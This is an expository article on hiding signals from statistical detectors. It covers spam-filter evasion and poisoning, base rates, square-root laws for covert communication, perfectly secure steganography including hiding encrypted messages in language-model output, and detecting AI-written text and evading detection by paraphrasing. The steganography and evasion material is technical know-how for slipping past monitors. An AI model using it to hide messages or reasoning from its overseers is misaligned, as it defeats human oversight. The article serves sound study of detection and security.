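# Hiding Signals in Noise from Statistical Classifiers, and Why Accuracy-Trained Predictors Can Be Manipulated Through Their Inputs

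## What a statistical classifier does and what the adversary controls

A statistical classifier is a rule that assigns an observation to a class using patterns in earlier data. Mail providers use classifiers to filter spam, banks to identify fraudulent payments, and network operators to detect intrusions. When the classes are "signal present" and "only noise", engineers usually call the rule a detector. In many of these uses, the party under observation, called the adversary, wants to go unnoticed and can influence some of the data the classifier uses. The signal is the trace the adversary's real activity leaves in the data, and the cover is the ordinary data around it. Researchers in information theory, computer security, economics and machine learning have studied how much of a signal can be hidden in its cover, and what happens to a classifier built from past data when someone chooses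 its inputs.

### A spam filter by hand

Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) describes a spam filter simple enough to work through on paper. Graham collected about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones and counted how often each word occurred in each set. From these counts he estimated the probability that a message containing a given word is spam, limited to the range 0.01 to 0.99. The words are the classifier's features, the properties it measures to make its decision. For a new message, the program takes the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5. It multiplies the fifteen probabilities to get *a*, multiplies their complements (1 − p) to get *b*, and computes a / (a + b). The result is the message's score, and a message that scores above the threshold of 0.9 goes to the spam folder.

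One spam in Graham's collection contained "madam", "promotion" and "republic", each with a spam probability of 0.99, along with innocent-looking words such as "shortest" (0.05) and "sorry" (0.08). Its score was 0.9027, barely above the spam threshold. If the sender had added "describe", which had never occurred in Graham's spam and so had a probability of 0.01, it would have replaced "valuable", the weakest of the fifteen words used to compute the score, and the score would have dropped to about 0.02. Graham picked this message because it was atypical. Most of his spam had fifteen or more words at 0.99, so adding one innocent word would not have got it past the filter.

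In logarithmic form, the classifier adds ln(p / (1 − p)) to a running total for each word, so "madam" adds 4.6, "describe" subtracts 4.6, and the threshold is 2.2. Many detectors work this way, adding up a weight for each feature and comparing the sum with a threshold. Their weakness is that a strongly negative feature cancels a strongly positive one even if the two are unrelated.

### False alarms, misses and rare signals

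A detector can report a signal that is absent (a false alarm) or overlook one that is present (a miss). Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Graham thought that for most users losing a legitimate message is about ten times worse than receiving a spam, so he biased the filter against false alarms by counting each occurrence of a word in legitimate mail twice. On his own mail, the filter then missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false alarms.

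Changing a detector's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better test would reduce both. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with 10,000 hypothetical employees, 10 of them spies, who take a lie detector test more accurate than any the council expected in practice. With a sensitive threshold, 8 of the 10 spies fail the test, but so do 1,598 loyal employees. With a threshold set to reduce false alarms, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

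The numbers look so bad because spies are rare. The share of cases in which the signal is present is the base rate, and the National Research Council found that it affects the ratio of false alarms to true detections far more than the threshold or the quality of the test does. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, 100 out of 100,000 cases contain the signal. A detector that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 will raise 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. That is about ten false alarms for each true one, so any given alarm has a 9% chance of being right.

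Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same calculation for a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from real intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would pay attention to the alarms by then.

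At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an operator who wants at least half the alarms to be real has to hold the false alarm rate to about 0.1%. This means raising the threshold until only about the most suspicious 0.1% of innocent cases exceed it. The adversary can avoid an alarm by staying just below that threshold, even if it looks more suspicious than nearly all innocent cases.

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions on data from a given distribution, is also a poor measure of a classifier when signals are rare. The stricter of the two lie detector settings classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly but lets most of the spies through. A rule that passed everybody would be more accurate, at 99.9%.

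### Training, and the assumption under it

Graham set his word probabilities by counting, with some trial and error. The more general recipe is to take a family of candidate rules and choose the one with the fewest errors on labelled past examples. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, gives the standard formulation, empirical risk minimization. For N past examples with features xᵢ and true classes yᵢ, training looks for the rule f that minimizes

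(1/N) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where L is the cost of a mistake. If every mistake costs 1 and every correct decision costs 0, this is simply the error rate on the past examples. The family of rules must not be too rich, or training will find something like a lookup table that reproduces the past perfectly and is useless on anything new.

The error rate on future cases is what matters, and the past rate can stand in for it only if future examples come from the training distribution, the one that produced the past examples. In ordinary applications this assumption is roughly true, or fails slowly, but an adversary who learns how the rule works has a reason to make it fail at once. The word "describe" was a good sign of innocent mail in 2002 because spammers did not yet have a reason to write it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) calls violations of this assumption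 the fundamental vulnerability of learning algorithms. Nelson adds that any learner that relies on a stable distribution is similarly exposed, not only rules that minimize past errors.

### What the adversary can change, and what it can know

A classifier's exposure to manipulation depends first on how much of its input the adversary controls. The sender of an email writes the entire message but cannot fully control its route or arrival time, and cannot control what the relaying servers add to the header. A person taking a polygraph test has partial control. The National Research Council noted that conscious effort can alter all the physiological signals a polygraph measures, though nobody had established whether an examinee can do this well enough to fool an examiner who is watching for it. Someone whose transactions all go through a fixed form may control only when to submit them.

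Huang and colleagues also distinguish between an adversary who can design a few data points from scratch, as a spammer can, and one who can change all of them slightly. An intruder on a backbone network is the second kind, because the detector works on traffic totals that include everyone else's traffic, and the intruder can add traffic but cannot remove other people's.

An attack depends on what the adversary knows as well as what it controls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the adversary knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which it knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe the results. In gray-box attacks, which lie between the two, the adversary may, for example, know the features but not the training data. Huang and colleagues advise designers to assume that the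 adversary knows the learning algorithm, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic hopes of secrecy. They think designers can more reasonably count on keeping the data private. Graham's filter kept its data private with little effort. He received plenty of mail containing the word "Lisp" and no spam that did, so the word worked as a kind of password. A spammer could learn that word from his essay but would have had to guess the equivalent for every other user.

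A sender can still learn a lot from a filter's decisions alone. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, showed how a sender with an account behind the filter can find out which words help a spam get through. The sender starts from a legitimate message that gets through and changes it one word at a time towards a spam until the filter blocks it. The message is now just over the threshold. The sender then adds dictionary words to it, one per test message, and any word that gets the message through again is a good word. The sender never needs to know a weight or a score. Sometimes an attacker doesn't even need access to the target. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes automated attacks on language models used as classifiers, in which text altered to mislead one model also misled models that were not used in the attack.

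In all these cases the rule is already fixed and the adversary chooses what to feed it. NIST calls this evasion, and it is the subject here. In a different attack, poisoning, the adversary corrupts the examples the rule is learned from. For example, Nelson sent a spam filter messages full of ordinary words. After training on them as spam, the filter treated ordinary words as evidence of spam and blocked legitimate mail. About 100 such messages in a training set of 10,000 made the filter unusable.

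Regular retraining makes the two kinds of attack more alike, because the inputs a classifier receives later become training examples. Retraining can also help the defender. When Lowd and Meek retrained their filters on spam padded with good words, the filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack. They noted that this works only if the filters are retrained faster than spammers find new words.

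### Three ways to hide

An adversary who controls some of the data can try to look random, so that the signal passes for noise. It can try to look ordinary by copying the measurable features of innocent cases. Or it can make only a small change to its activity, aimed at a weakness in the particular classifier. Lowd and Meek's experiments include a version of each strategy and measure all three by how many words a sender must add to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

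Two filters were trained on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. A naive Bayes filter, related to Graham's, calculates each word's weight independently, based on how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. A maximum entropy filter adjusts all the weights together to get the labels right. With both set to a false alarm rate of 10%, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages.

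| Words the sender adds | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | backfires | backfires | none |
| Common English words | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 | none |
| Words common in English but rare in spam | 112–257 | 149–735 | none |
| First good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,000–4,300 |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 62,000–69,000 |

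Random words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. We can infer little about randomness in general from this result, because ordinary mail is not random and random words don't resemble it. The tactic is more likely to work where the cover is itself noise. Common words did help, but it took about a thousand of them, which is a lot to add to an advertisement. Common words are also a crude imitation of ordinary writing, and senders now have better tools. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails (2025)* cites experiments in which spam detection accuracy fell from 96% to 78% when ChatGPT had written the spam.

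The targeted change needed by far the fewest added words, but it required the sender to send test messages. Lowd and Meek judged 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million spams delivered, but not for reaching 1,000 accounts. Adding nine words was enough to get spam past the filter with the lower error rate.

### Any detector, or this detector

Whether any detector could tell the adversary's data from the cover depends only on the probability distributions of the data with and without the signal. If the two distributions are identical, every detector flags the same share of signals as of innocent cases, so none can do better than chance. If they differ, the size of the difference limits how well the best possible detector can do. Statisticians measure this difference with total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to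 the same event, or with relative entropy, which adds up over independent observations.

The other question is whether the detector in use picks up the signal. An adversary can succeed here even when they do badly on the first question. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on an intrusion detector that compared short runs of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, with runs recorded during normal use. The attackers rewrote known exploits so that the shortest run that never occurred in normal use was longer than the detector's window. Every run the detector checked therefore matched one it had recorded, although a long enough window would have included the unfamiliar sequence.

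Graham was optimistic about stopping spam. He argued that to beat a filter like his, spammers would have to make their mail indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, and a sales pitch is hard to disguise. In Lowd and Meek's attack, the sender left the sales pitch unchanged and added nine words. Half of the spam that the maximum entropy filter had been blocking then got through, although anyone who opened it would still have recognized it as an advertisement.

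## How much signal known noise can hide

Suppose the operator of a detector knows exactly how the data behave with and without the signal. Write P₀ for the distribution of the cover alone and P₁ for the distribution when the signal is present. Any detector, however it works inside, amounts to a set of observations that trigger an alarm. Its false alarm rate is the probability of that set under P₀, and its detection rate is the probability of the same set under P₁. The gap between the two rates cannot exceed the largest gap on any set, which is the total variation distance (TV). The miss rate is 1 minus the detection rate, so

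false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(P₀, P₁).

This holds with equality for the best possible test, which raises an alarm whenever the data are more probable under P₁ than under P₀. The total variation distance is TV = ½ Σ |p₀(x) − p₁(x)|, where the sum runs over all possible observations x.

A detector that never raises an alarm has a false alarm rate of 0 and a miss rate of 1, for a total of 1, and random guessing gives the same total. If the distance is 0.1, the best detector reduces the total to 0.9. An operator who tolerates 1% false alarms can then catch at most 11% of signals, and more computing power or training data cannot raise that limit. By the same inequality, a detector that catches 60% of signals with 5% false alarms shows that the distance is at least 0.55, even if nobody can write down the two distributions.

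Total variation distance is awkward for long series of data, because the distance for one observation does not determine the distance for n of them. Relative entropy is easier to handle. Its definition is

D(P₀‖P₁) = Σ p₀(x) ln(p₀(x) / p₁(x)),

the average, over data from the cover, of the logarithm of how much better P₀ explains the data than P₁ does. The probabilities of independent observations multiply, so their logarithms add, and n observations have n times the relative entropy of one. Graham's spam filter kept a running total of word weights in much the same way. Relative entropy is the average amount by which the ideal version of such a total moves with each observation.

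Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(D/2), uses the KL divergence D (in nats) to bound the total variation distance TV, which limits how well any detector can perform. If each observation contributes D, the total variation distance after n observations is at most √(nD/2).

### A slightly biased coin

If a sender can bias a fair coin so that it lands heads with probability ½ + e, the total variation distance between one biased flip and one fair flip is e. The relative entropy is −½ ln(1 − 4e²), or about 2e² when e is small. After n flips the relative entropy is about 2ne², so by Pinsker's inequality the distance is at most about e√n. The table gives values for e = 0.001, calculated with the normal approximation to the number of heads.

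| Flips | Extra heads on average | Standard deviation | Distance | Share caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 158 | 0.25 | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.68 | 14% |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,581 | 0.998 | 99.9% |

In 10,000 flips, a coin tilted to land heads 50.1% of the time adds an average of 10 heads, while chance typically moves the count by 50. The best test raises an alarm at anything above 5,005 heads, and it is wrong about 46% of the time whether or not the coin is tilted. In a million flips, the surplus is two standard deviations, and both error rates fall to 16%. An operator who has to hold false alarms to 0.1% because signals are rare would still miss six tilted coins out of seven.

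The sender can also adjust the tilt to the number of flips. To keep the distance below 0.1, e has to be about 0.1/√n, which gives 0.1√n extra heads. The number of extra heads therefore grows only tenfold when the number of flips grows a hundredfold, from 10 in 10,000 flips to 100 in a million and 1,000 in 100 million.

### The square root law

The same rule applies to radio messages, as Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. The sender transmits a sequence of n numbers, and the receiver hears each number plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. A warden listens through noise of power σ² and tries to work out whether the sender is transmitting. When the sender is off, the warden hears only noise. The sender and receiver share a secret codebook that assigns a random-looking sequence to every possible message,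 and they use it only once. The warden knows how they made the codebook but not what is in it.

The sender draws the sequences in the codebook from a Gaussian distribution with power P. Without the codebook, the warden cannot tell signal from noise in any single reading. The transmission just makes the noise slightly louder, with power σ² + P instead of σ². Writing x for the ratio P/σ², the relative entropy per reading is

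D = ½ [ln(1 + x) − x/(1 + x)].

For small x, ln(1 + x) is about x − x²/2 and x/(1 + x) is about x − x². The terms in x cancel, leaving D ≈ x²/4. This quadratic growth doesn't depend on the Gaussian formula. Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions match and positive when the noise is slightly too loud or too quiet, so its curve is flat at x = 0 and rises with the square of the change. Halving the power therefore leaves a quarter of the evidence in each reading.

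Over n readings, Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to x√n / (2√2). To keep it below some small ε, the sender needs

P ≤ 2√2 ε σ² / √n,

so the power has to fall as 1 over the square root of n. The information that reaches the receiver falls more slowly than the evidence does. At low power it is proportional to x, about x/2 natural units (nats, worth 1.44 bits each) per reading if the receiver's noise is as strong as the warden's. Multiplying by n gives a message of about √2 ε √n nats. Longer transmissions can carry longer secret messages, but only in proportion to √n.

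With a million readings and ε = 0.1, the signal can have about 0.03% of the power of the noise, and the message can be about 200 bits long, or 25 characters of text. A sender who did not need to hide from the warden could transmit at the same power as the noise and send 500,000 bits. With 100 million readings, the hidden message grows to 2,000 bits and the open one to 50 million.

The law has a converse, which is that no cleverer code can beat the limit. The warden needs only an accurate value for the noise power and a simple detector that averages the squares of the readings. With noise alone, the average is σ² with a standard deviation of σ²√(2/n), which is 0.14% of the noise power for a million readings. The hidden signal above moves the average by a fifth of a standard deviation, as the 10 extra heads did in 10,000 flips. A signal with 1% of the noise power would move it by seven standard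 deviations. If the signal's power falls more slowly than 1/√n, the warden eventually detects the signal however the sender encodes it. If it falls that fast, the receiver cannot reliably decode more than a constant multiple of √n bits, even with a longer shared secret or repeated messages.

Later work determined the constant. In *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) limited the total relative entropy at the warden to δ and found that the longest hidden message in Gaussian noise approaches √(nδ) nats, whatever the noise power. More noise lets the sender transmit at higher power, but in their model it also affects the receiver equally, so the two effects cancel. The sender can hide a longer message only if the warden's reception is worse than the receiver's. *First- and Second-Order Bounds for Covert Communication Over AWGN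 Channels*, by Yu, Ying and colleagues (2023), shows that doubling the warden's noise power alone doubles the main term of the message length. It also derives a correction for transmissions of finite length, which grows as the fourth root of n. If the receiver may misread at most 1% of messages, this correction reduces the 200 bits in the example by about 55, up to a smaller logarithmic term.

The shape of the noise matters more than its strength. Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2024), in *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels*, showed that the constant is at most √(2V), where V is the variance of the logarithm of the noise's probability density. This bound is 1 for Gaussian noise and 1.41 for Laplace noise, which has more frequent large spikes. Noise that is equally likely to take any value in a fixed range has a constant density, so V is zero and the noise hides nothing. Adding a signal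 to it pushes some readings outside the range, which noise alone could never do.

Hiding a signal can require the sender and receiver to share a long secret key. In one of the schemes of Bash and colleagues, the key is a list of which roughly √n of the n time slots to use. With a million slots and a thousand in use, the list takes about 20,000 bits, far more than the message. Yu and colleagues found that a key of order √n bits is enough, and that the parties need no key when the warden's channel is sufficiently noisier than the receiver's.

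The same law holds for steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking data such as image files. A sender can safely alter only about √n symbols in a file of n symbols. Each alteration can carry several bits because the file reaches the receiver without noise, so the message can be somewhat longer than √n bits.

### When the sender makes the noise

The square root law assumes that the noise comes from a source other than the sender and that an idle sender is silent. The law no longer applies if the sender may also broadcast noise while idle. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work in which the sender fills the gaps between messages with random symbols that have the same distribution as a message. The warden always detects a transmission but cannot tell when it contains a message. The sender can then communicate at the full rate of the channel, and the length of the hidden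 message grows in proportion to n.

The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed the standard definition of security, which Wang and Moulin restate in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*. A scheme is perfectly secure if the relative entropy between the cover with a message and the cover without one is zero, so the two distributions are identical. A weaker version requires the relative entropy to stay below a small number ε. For long streams, Cachin also suggested that the relative entropy divided by the length should tend to zero. Wang and Moulin object that this can hold while the total grows without limit. For example, if the total after n symbols is √n nats, then after a million symbols it is 1,000 nats, or 0.001 per symbol, and a detector with that much evidence would almost never be wrong.

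*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2008) gives a perfectly secure scheme simple enough to run by hand. Suppose a source emits independent symbols, and the sender passes them on in pairs. Because the symbols are independent, the pair *ab* is exactly as likely as *ba*, whatever the probabilities of *a* and *b*. To send a 0, the sender puts the pair in alphabetical order, and to send a 1, in reverse order. A pair such as *aa* carries no message bit and goes through unchanged. If the message bits are distributed like fair coin flips, the output has exactly the same distribution as the source. The sender does not need to know that distribution.

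Encryption makes the message bits look like fair coin flips. A one-time pad does so exactly, and a modern cipher does so for any observer with limited computing power. An encrypted message can therefore replace the random choices that go into producing a cover. The hidden message can carry at most as many bits per symbol as the cover's entropy, which is the average number of random bits used to produce each symbol. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per flip, but swapping pairs sends only one bit per four flips because only half the pairs are unequal. Longer blocks can carry more bits per flip. Ten flips with five heads have 252 equally likely orderings, enough to encode nearly eight bits, and Ryabko and Ryabko prove that the rate approaches the entropy as the blocks grow. A sender who produces the coin flips from scratch can write the encrypted bits directly as heads and tails, so a million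 flips carry a million bits at a distance of zero from ordinary flips.

Modern versions use a language model as the source. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a program normally picks one at random. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota et al., 2024) describes an algorithm that lets the encrypted message influence these picks while keeping each text's probability, averaged over messages, exactly the same. Within that constraint, the algorithm is designed to make the text reveal as much of the message as possible to a receiver who has the same model.

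This depends on two conditions. First, the sender and receiver normally need a shared key, because the message would not look random without encryption. The pair-swapping scheme needs no other secret, since anyone can extract the hidden bits but nobody without the key can tell them from noise. Second, the sender has to know the cover exactly, or at least know which versions of it are equally likely. Ryabko and Ryabko's general scheme needs only a limit on how many earlier symbols the next one depends on, but natural text and photographs have no such simple limit. Ryabko and Ryabko prove that some sources are so complex that any program hiding a message proportional in length to the cover would have to be exponentially long, and they think human writing is probably one of these sources.

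As Wang and Moulin describe it, Cachin gets around this by searching a large stock of genuine covers for one that happens to encode the right message under an agreed rule. This works for any kind of cover but is impractically slow. Sending 10 bits requires searching about a thousand covers, and sending 20 requires about a million.

The square root law applies again if the sender's model of the cover is even slightly wrong, because any nonzero relative entropy per symbol accumulates as more symbols are sent. Suppose the error is two millionths of a nat per symbol, the same as for the coin with e = 0.001. It is practically undetectable after 10,000 symbols, but after 10 million it is large enough to expose the sender.

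Perfect steganography works because the sender does not care which innocent-looking output goes out, provided the receiver can decode it. People who want to hide a harmful act rarely have this freedom. A casino employee who controls the coin and has bet on heads profits from extra heads, but a detector counts heads, and rearranging fair flips does not produce more of them. An embezzler has to move money and an intruder has to copy files, which changes the data if the detector sees the accounts or the traffic. Like the radio sender, these adversaries can spread the act over more cover, but at the same risk of detection, a thief who wants ten times as much money needs about a hundred times as many transactions to hide it in.

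### Detecting AI-written text

A text from a language model may contain a perfectly hidden message and still be recognizable as the work of a language model. For a detector of AI-written text, human writing is the cover, and the relevant distance is the one between the two kinds of text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used it to derive a limit on all such detectors. They measured performance by the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate. The area equals the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most TV, and it cannot exceed 1. The area under that ceiling is

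½ + TV − TV²/2.

At a distance of 0.1 this is 0.595, barely better than guessing, and at 0.2 it is 0.68. A teacher can catch 90% of AI-written essays while accusing at most 1% of honest students only if the distance is at least 0.89.

The formula is correct for any two distributions, but the pessimistic conclusion that many readers drew from it also assumes that better language models come closer to human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues called this assumption intuitive and offered two experiments as evidence. In the first, larger neural networks imitated an artificial language more closely, using texts three tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). In the second, larger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, came closer to the web text used for comparison. To make the second calculation feasible, the researchers sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups. Grouping can shrink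 the distance between two distributions but never increase it, so the true distances may have been much larger. These experiments are weak evidence about later models, which developers train to be helpful assistants as well as to imitate human text.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one text to go on. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. As the number of independent samples grows, the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast, however small it is for a single sample. The number of samples needed grows as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample. If each post carried as much evidence as one flip of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time instead of 50% (a distance of 0.1), about 80 posts would raise the area under the curve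 to 0.9. Posts from one account are not really independent, and a second version of the theorem accounts for dependence between samples, which raises the number needed.

Their experiments are consistent with this. On news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs, the performance of OpenAI's detectors rose from around 50% to 90% as the passages got longer. In another test, a simple classifier improved from 73% to 97% when it was given two texts from the same kind of source instead of one. The extra evidence probably doesn't explain all of that second improvement. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent text would raise 73% to only about 81%.

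The two papers are mathematically compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues' distance applies to whatever the detector sees, and Chakraborty and colleagues showed how it grows when the detector sees more. A survey from the same year, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), traced the disagreement to whether a detector can collect more or longer texts, which a teacher with one short essay often cannot do. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that even with longer texts, the error approaches zero only under further assumptions about how the two kinds of text differ as the text gets longer. For example, if all the telltale differences were in the opening paragraph, reading the next ten pages would not help.

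By 2026, detectors worked much better in practice than the 2023 debate suggested. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts sampled from a standard benchmark and every text in a set from recent language models. Zero errors in 200 human texts is still compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 1.5%, so this test alone would not justify accusing students. Larger tests support the result, though. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran both detectors on application essays from before ChatGPT's release and found very low false alarm rates. The rates rose sharply when the researchers also counted essays that the detectors had labelled "mixed". For GPTZero, counting these essays and relaxing the confidence threshold raised the rate about tenfold. The study could not measure how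 often the detectors missed AI text, because nobody knows which later applicants used AI.

Detectors still differ in quality. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven, and Pangram had the highest overall score at 0.982, ahead of GPTZero at 0.909. Originality.ai caught more AI text than some rivals but also flagged more human text. *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) reported that the leading general-purpose language models could match trained detectors when given a single text, with false alarm rates close to zero on 9,687 human documents. One of these models cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

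If a detector makes almost no errors of either kind, the distance between the human and machine texts in the test must be close to 1. Ordinary documents straight from current models can still be told apart from human writing, despite fears that the two would soon overlap too much.

But a writer who wants to evade detection can try to reduce the distance. Sadasivan and colleagues had a second language model rewrite passages of about 300 tokens several times. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate of one of OpenAI's detectors fell from 100% to 60%. The rate for a detector of watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a developer plants in a model's output, fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Human raters thought most rewritten passages preserved the content well. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that paraphrasing hurt detection, by about 15%, though detection still improved with longer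 passages.

AI-written text also changes whenever a new model comes out, even if nobody is trying to evade detection. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examined this problem in scientific abstracts, using detectors set to flag 1% of human-written ones. If a journal trained a separate detector for each new model and flagged any abstract that at least one of them picked out, false alarms would accumulate, and ten detectors could together flag up to 10% of human-written abstracts.

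## Why predictable noise hides less than unpredictable noise

A detector can subtract any part of the noise that it can predict, so only the remainder, called the residual, can hide a signal. Suppose the traffic on a company's network swings between 100 and 900 gigabytes an hour over the day, but stays within about 10 gigabytes of the average for that hour of the week. At three in the morning, an intruder copies 50 gigabytes. A detector that raises an alarm only above 900 gigabytes misses this, but one that first subtracts the average for that hour finds a jump about five times the usual deviation.

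Predictable noise hides a signal only from a detector that fails to model the noise. Relying on it is risky because the adversary has to guess how good the detector's model is, and the operator can later reanalyze stored data with a better model.

### Subtracting a public signal

Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, calculated how subtraction changes the square root law for hidden radio messages. In their model, the warden receives the sum of the hidden signal (if there is one), a public signal such as a broadcast in a standard format, and the noise of the warden's own receiver. The warden knows the public signal's format and timing and has measured how the channel distorts it. The warden uses this knowledge and the readings to estimate the public signal, then subtracts the estimate from the readings.

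The estimate is never perfect, because hardware distorts signals and measurements of the channel contain errors. When nobody is sending a hidden message, the residual has variance

σ₀² = σ_W² + σ_e²,

where σ_W² is the variance of the warden's receiver noise and σ_e² is the variance of the cancellation error. (For signals that average zero, as here, variance is the same as power.) The longest message that the sender can hide in n readings is then about

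σ₀² / (σ_B² ln 2) × √(δn) bits,

where σ_B² is the variance of the intended receiver's noise and δ is the total relative entropy that the sender is willing to give the warden. The power of the public signal does not appear in the formula. A public signal a thousand times stronger than the receiver noise adds nothing to the hidden message if the warden can subtract all of it.

The table applies the formula to a million readings with δ = 0.02, which by Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to 0.1. Both receivers have noise of variance 1.

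| What the warden cannot subtract | Residual variance | Hidden message |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver noise only | 1 | 204 bits |
| Receiver noise and a cancellation error of variance 0.5 | 1.5 | 306 bits |
| Receiver noise and all of a public noise of variance 100 | 101 | 20,600 bits |

In the last row, the public noise is Gaussian and the warden cannot predict any of it, but the intended receiver can still remove it, perhaps because the sender and receiver share the key that generated it. If the noise disturbed the warden and the receiver equally, the limit would stay at 204 bits. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude such shared secrets from their model, so the last row uses their formula for a case they did not study.

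A sender who wrongly relies on that public noise to hide a signal is easy to catch. Sending 20,600 bits takes a power of about 0.029, which raises the average power of the raw readings by a fifth of a standard deviation and is practically undetectable. If the warden can subtract the public noise, the same signal raises the average power of what is left by 20 standard deviations. A smaller misjudgement does less damage. Assuming a cancellation error of 0.5 when there is none raises the relative entropy from 0.02 to 0.045 and the limit on the distance from 0.1 to 0.15.

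The formula also covers residuals whose variance changes over time in a way both sides know. The sender should then make signal power proportional to the square of the residual variance, which concentrates it in the noisiest moments. If the variance is 1 for half of the readings and 3 for the other half, the sender can hide about 456 bits, compared with 408 if the variance is always 2.

These results assume that the warden can track the public signal, that the intended receiver can remove it, and that the sender has hidden nothing in that signal's format or timing. The hidden signal must also become weak relative to the residual as the transmission gets longer. Most importantly, the residual without a hidden signal must be Gaussian noise whose variance the warden knows, and subtracting the public signal must not remove part of the hidden one. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that under these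 conditions no other way of encoding the message, including rare strong bursts, does better. They did not cover a warden who remains unsure of the residual's variance, and in that case the sender may be able to hide far more.

### When the warden does not know the noise power

With enough readings, the warden can measure the total power almost exactly, but no number of readings will show how much of it is noise. Suppose the noise power could be anywhere between 79% and 126% of its nominal value, an uncertainty of one decibel either way. A total of 110% could then be noise at 110%, or noise at 100% plus a hidden signal at 10%.

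*SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (Tandra and Sahai, 2008) defines the SNR wall as the signal-to-noise ratio below which no amount of observation makes a detector reliable. If the noise power is uncertain by one decibel, the wall for a detector that measures power is a signal power of 46% of the nominal noise power. A sender who stays below the wall doesn't have to reduce power as the transmission gets longer, so the hidden message can grow in proportion to n instead of √n. Researchers call this a positive covert rate, because the number of hidden bits per reading no longer falls towards zero.

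*On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the wall exaggerates how safe the sender is. The wall marks where a detector can fail if the noise is at the worst possible level for the warden. That worst case matters to an engineer who needs a detector to work every time, but a sender needs the detector to fail nearly every time. With a signal just below 46%, the warden could set a threshold that gave the right answer at all but the most extreme noise levels.

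He and colleagues therefore averaged over the possible noise levels, assuming that all values in decibels within the range are equally likely. If the false alarm and miss rates must add up to at least 1 − ε, the sender's power at the warden can be at most

(ρ^(2ε−1) − 1/ρ) × nominal noise power,

where the noise power lies between 1/ρ and ρ times its nominal value. For an uncertainty of one decibel (ρ = 1.26) and ε = 0.1, the limit is 3.7% of the nominal noise power, less than a tenth of the wall. That is still a lot. If the intended receiver gets the signal at the same strength, with noise at the nominal level, the sender can hide about 26,500 bits in a million readings and 2.65 million bits in 100 million. With known noise power, the corresponding figures are 204 and 2,040 bits. The rate does fall to zero as ε does, so a sender who insists on being almost perfectly undetectable gains little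 from the warden's uncertainty.

An unknown but constant noise level protects the sender only until the warden measures it. *Covert communications when the warden does not know the background noise power* (2016) shows that a warden who watches many periods in which the sender might transmit can often hold the sender to the square root law, because the quiet periods reveal the noise power. To keep a positive rate, the sender needs noise whose power keeps changing, so that the warden has no constant baseline for comparison (*Hiding Information in Noise*, 2015).

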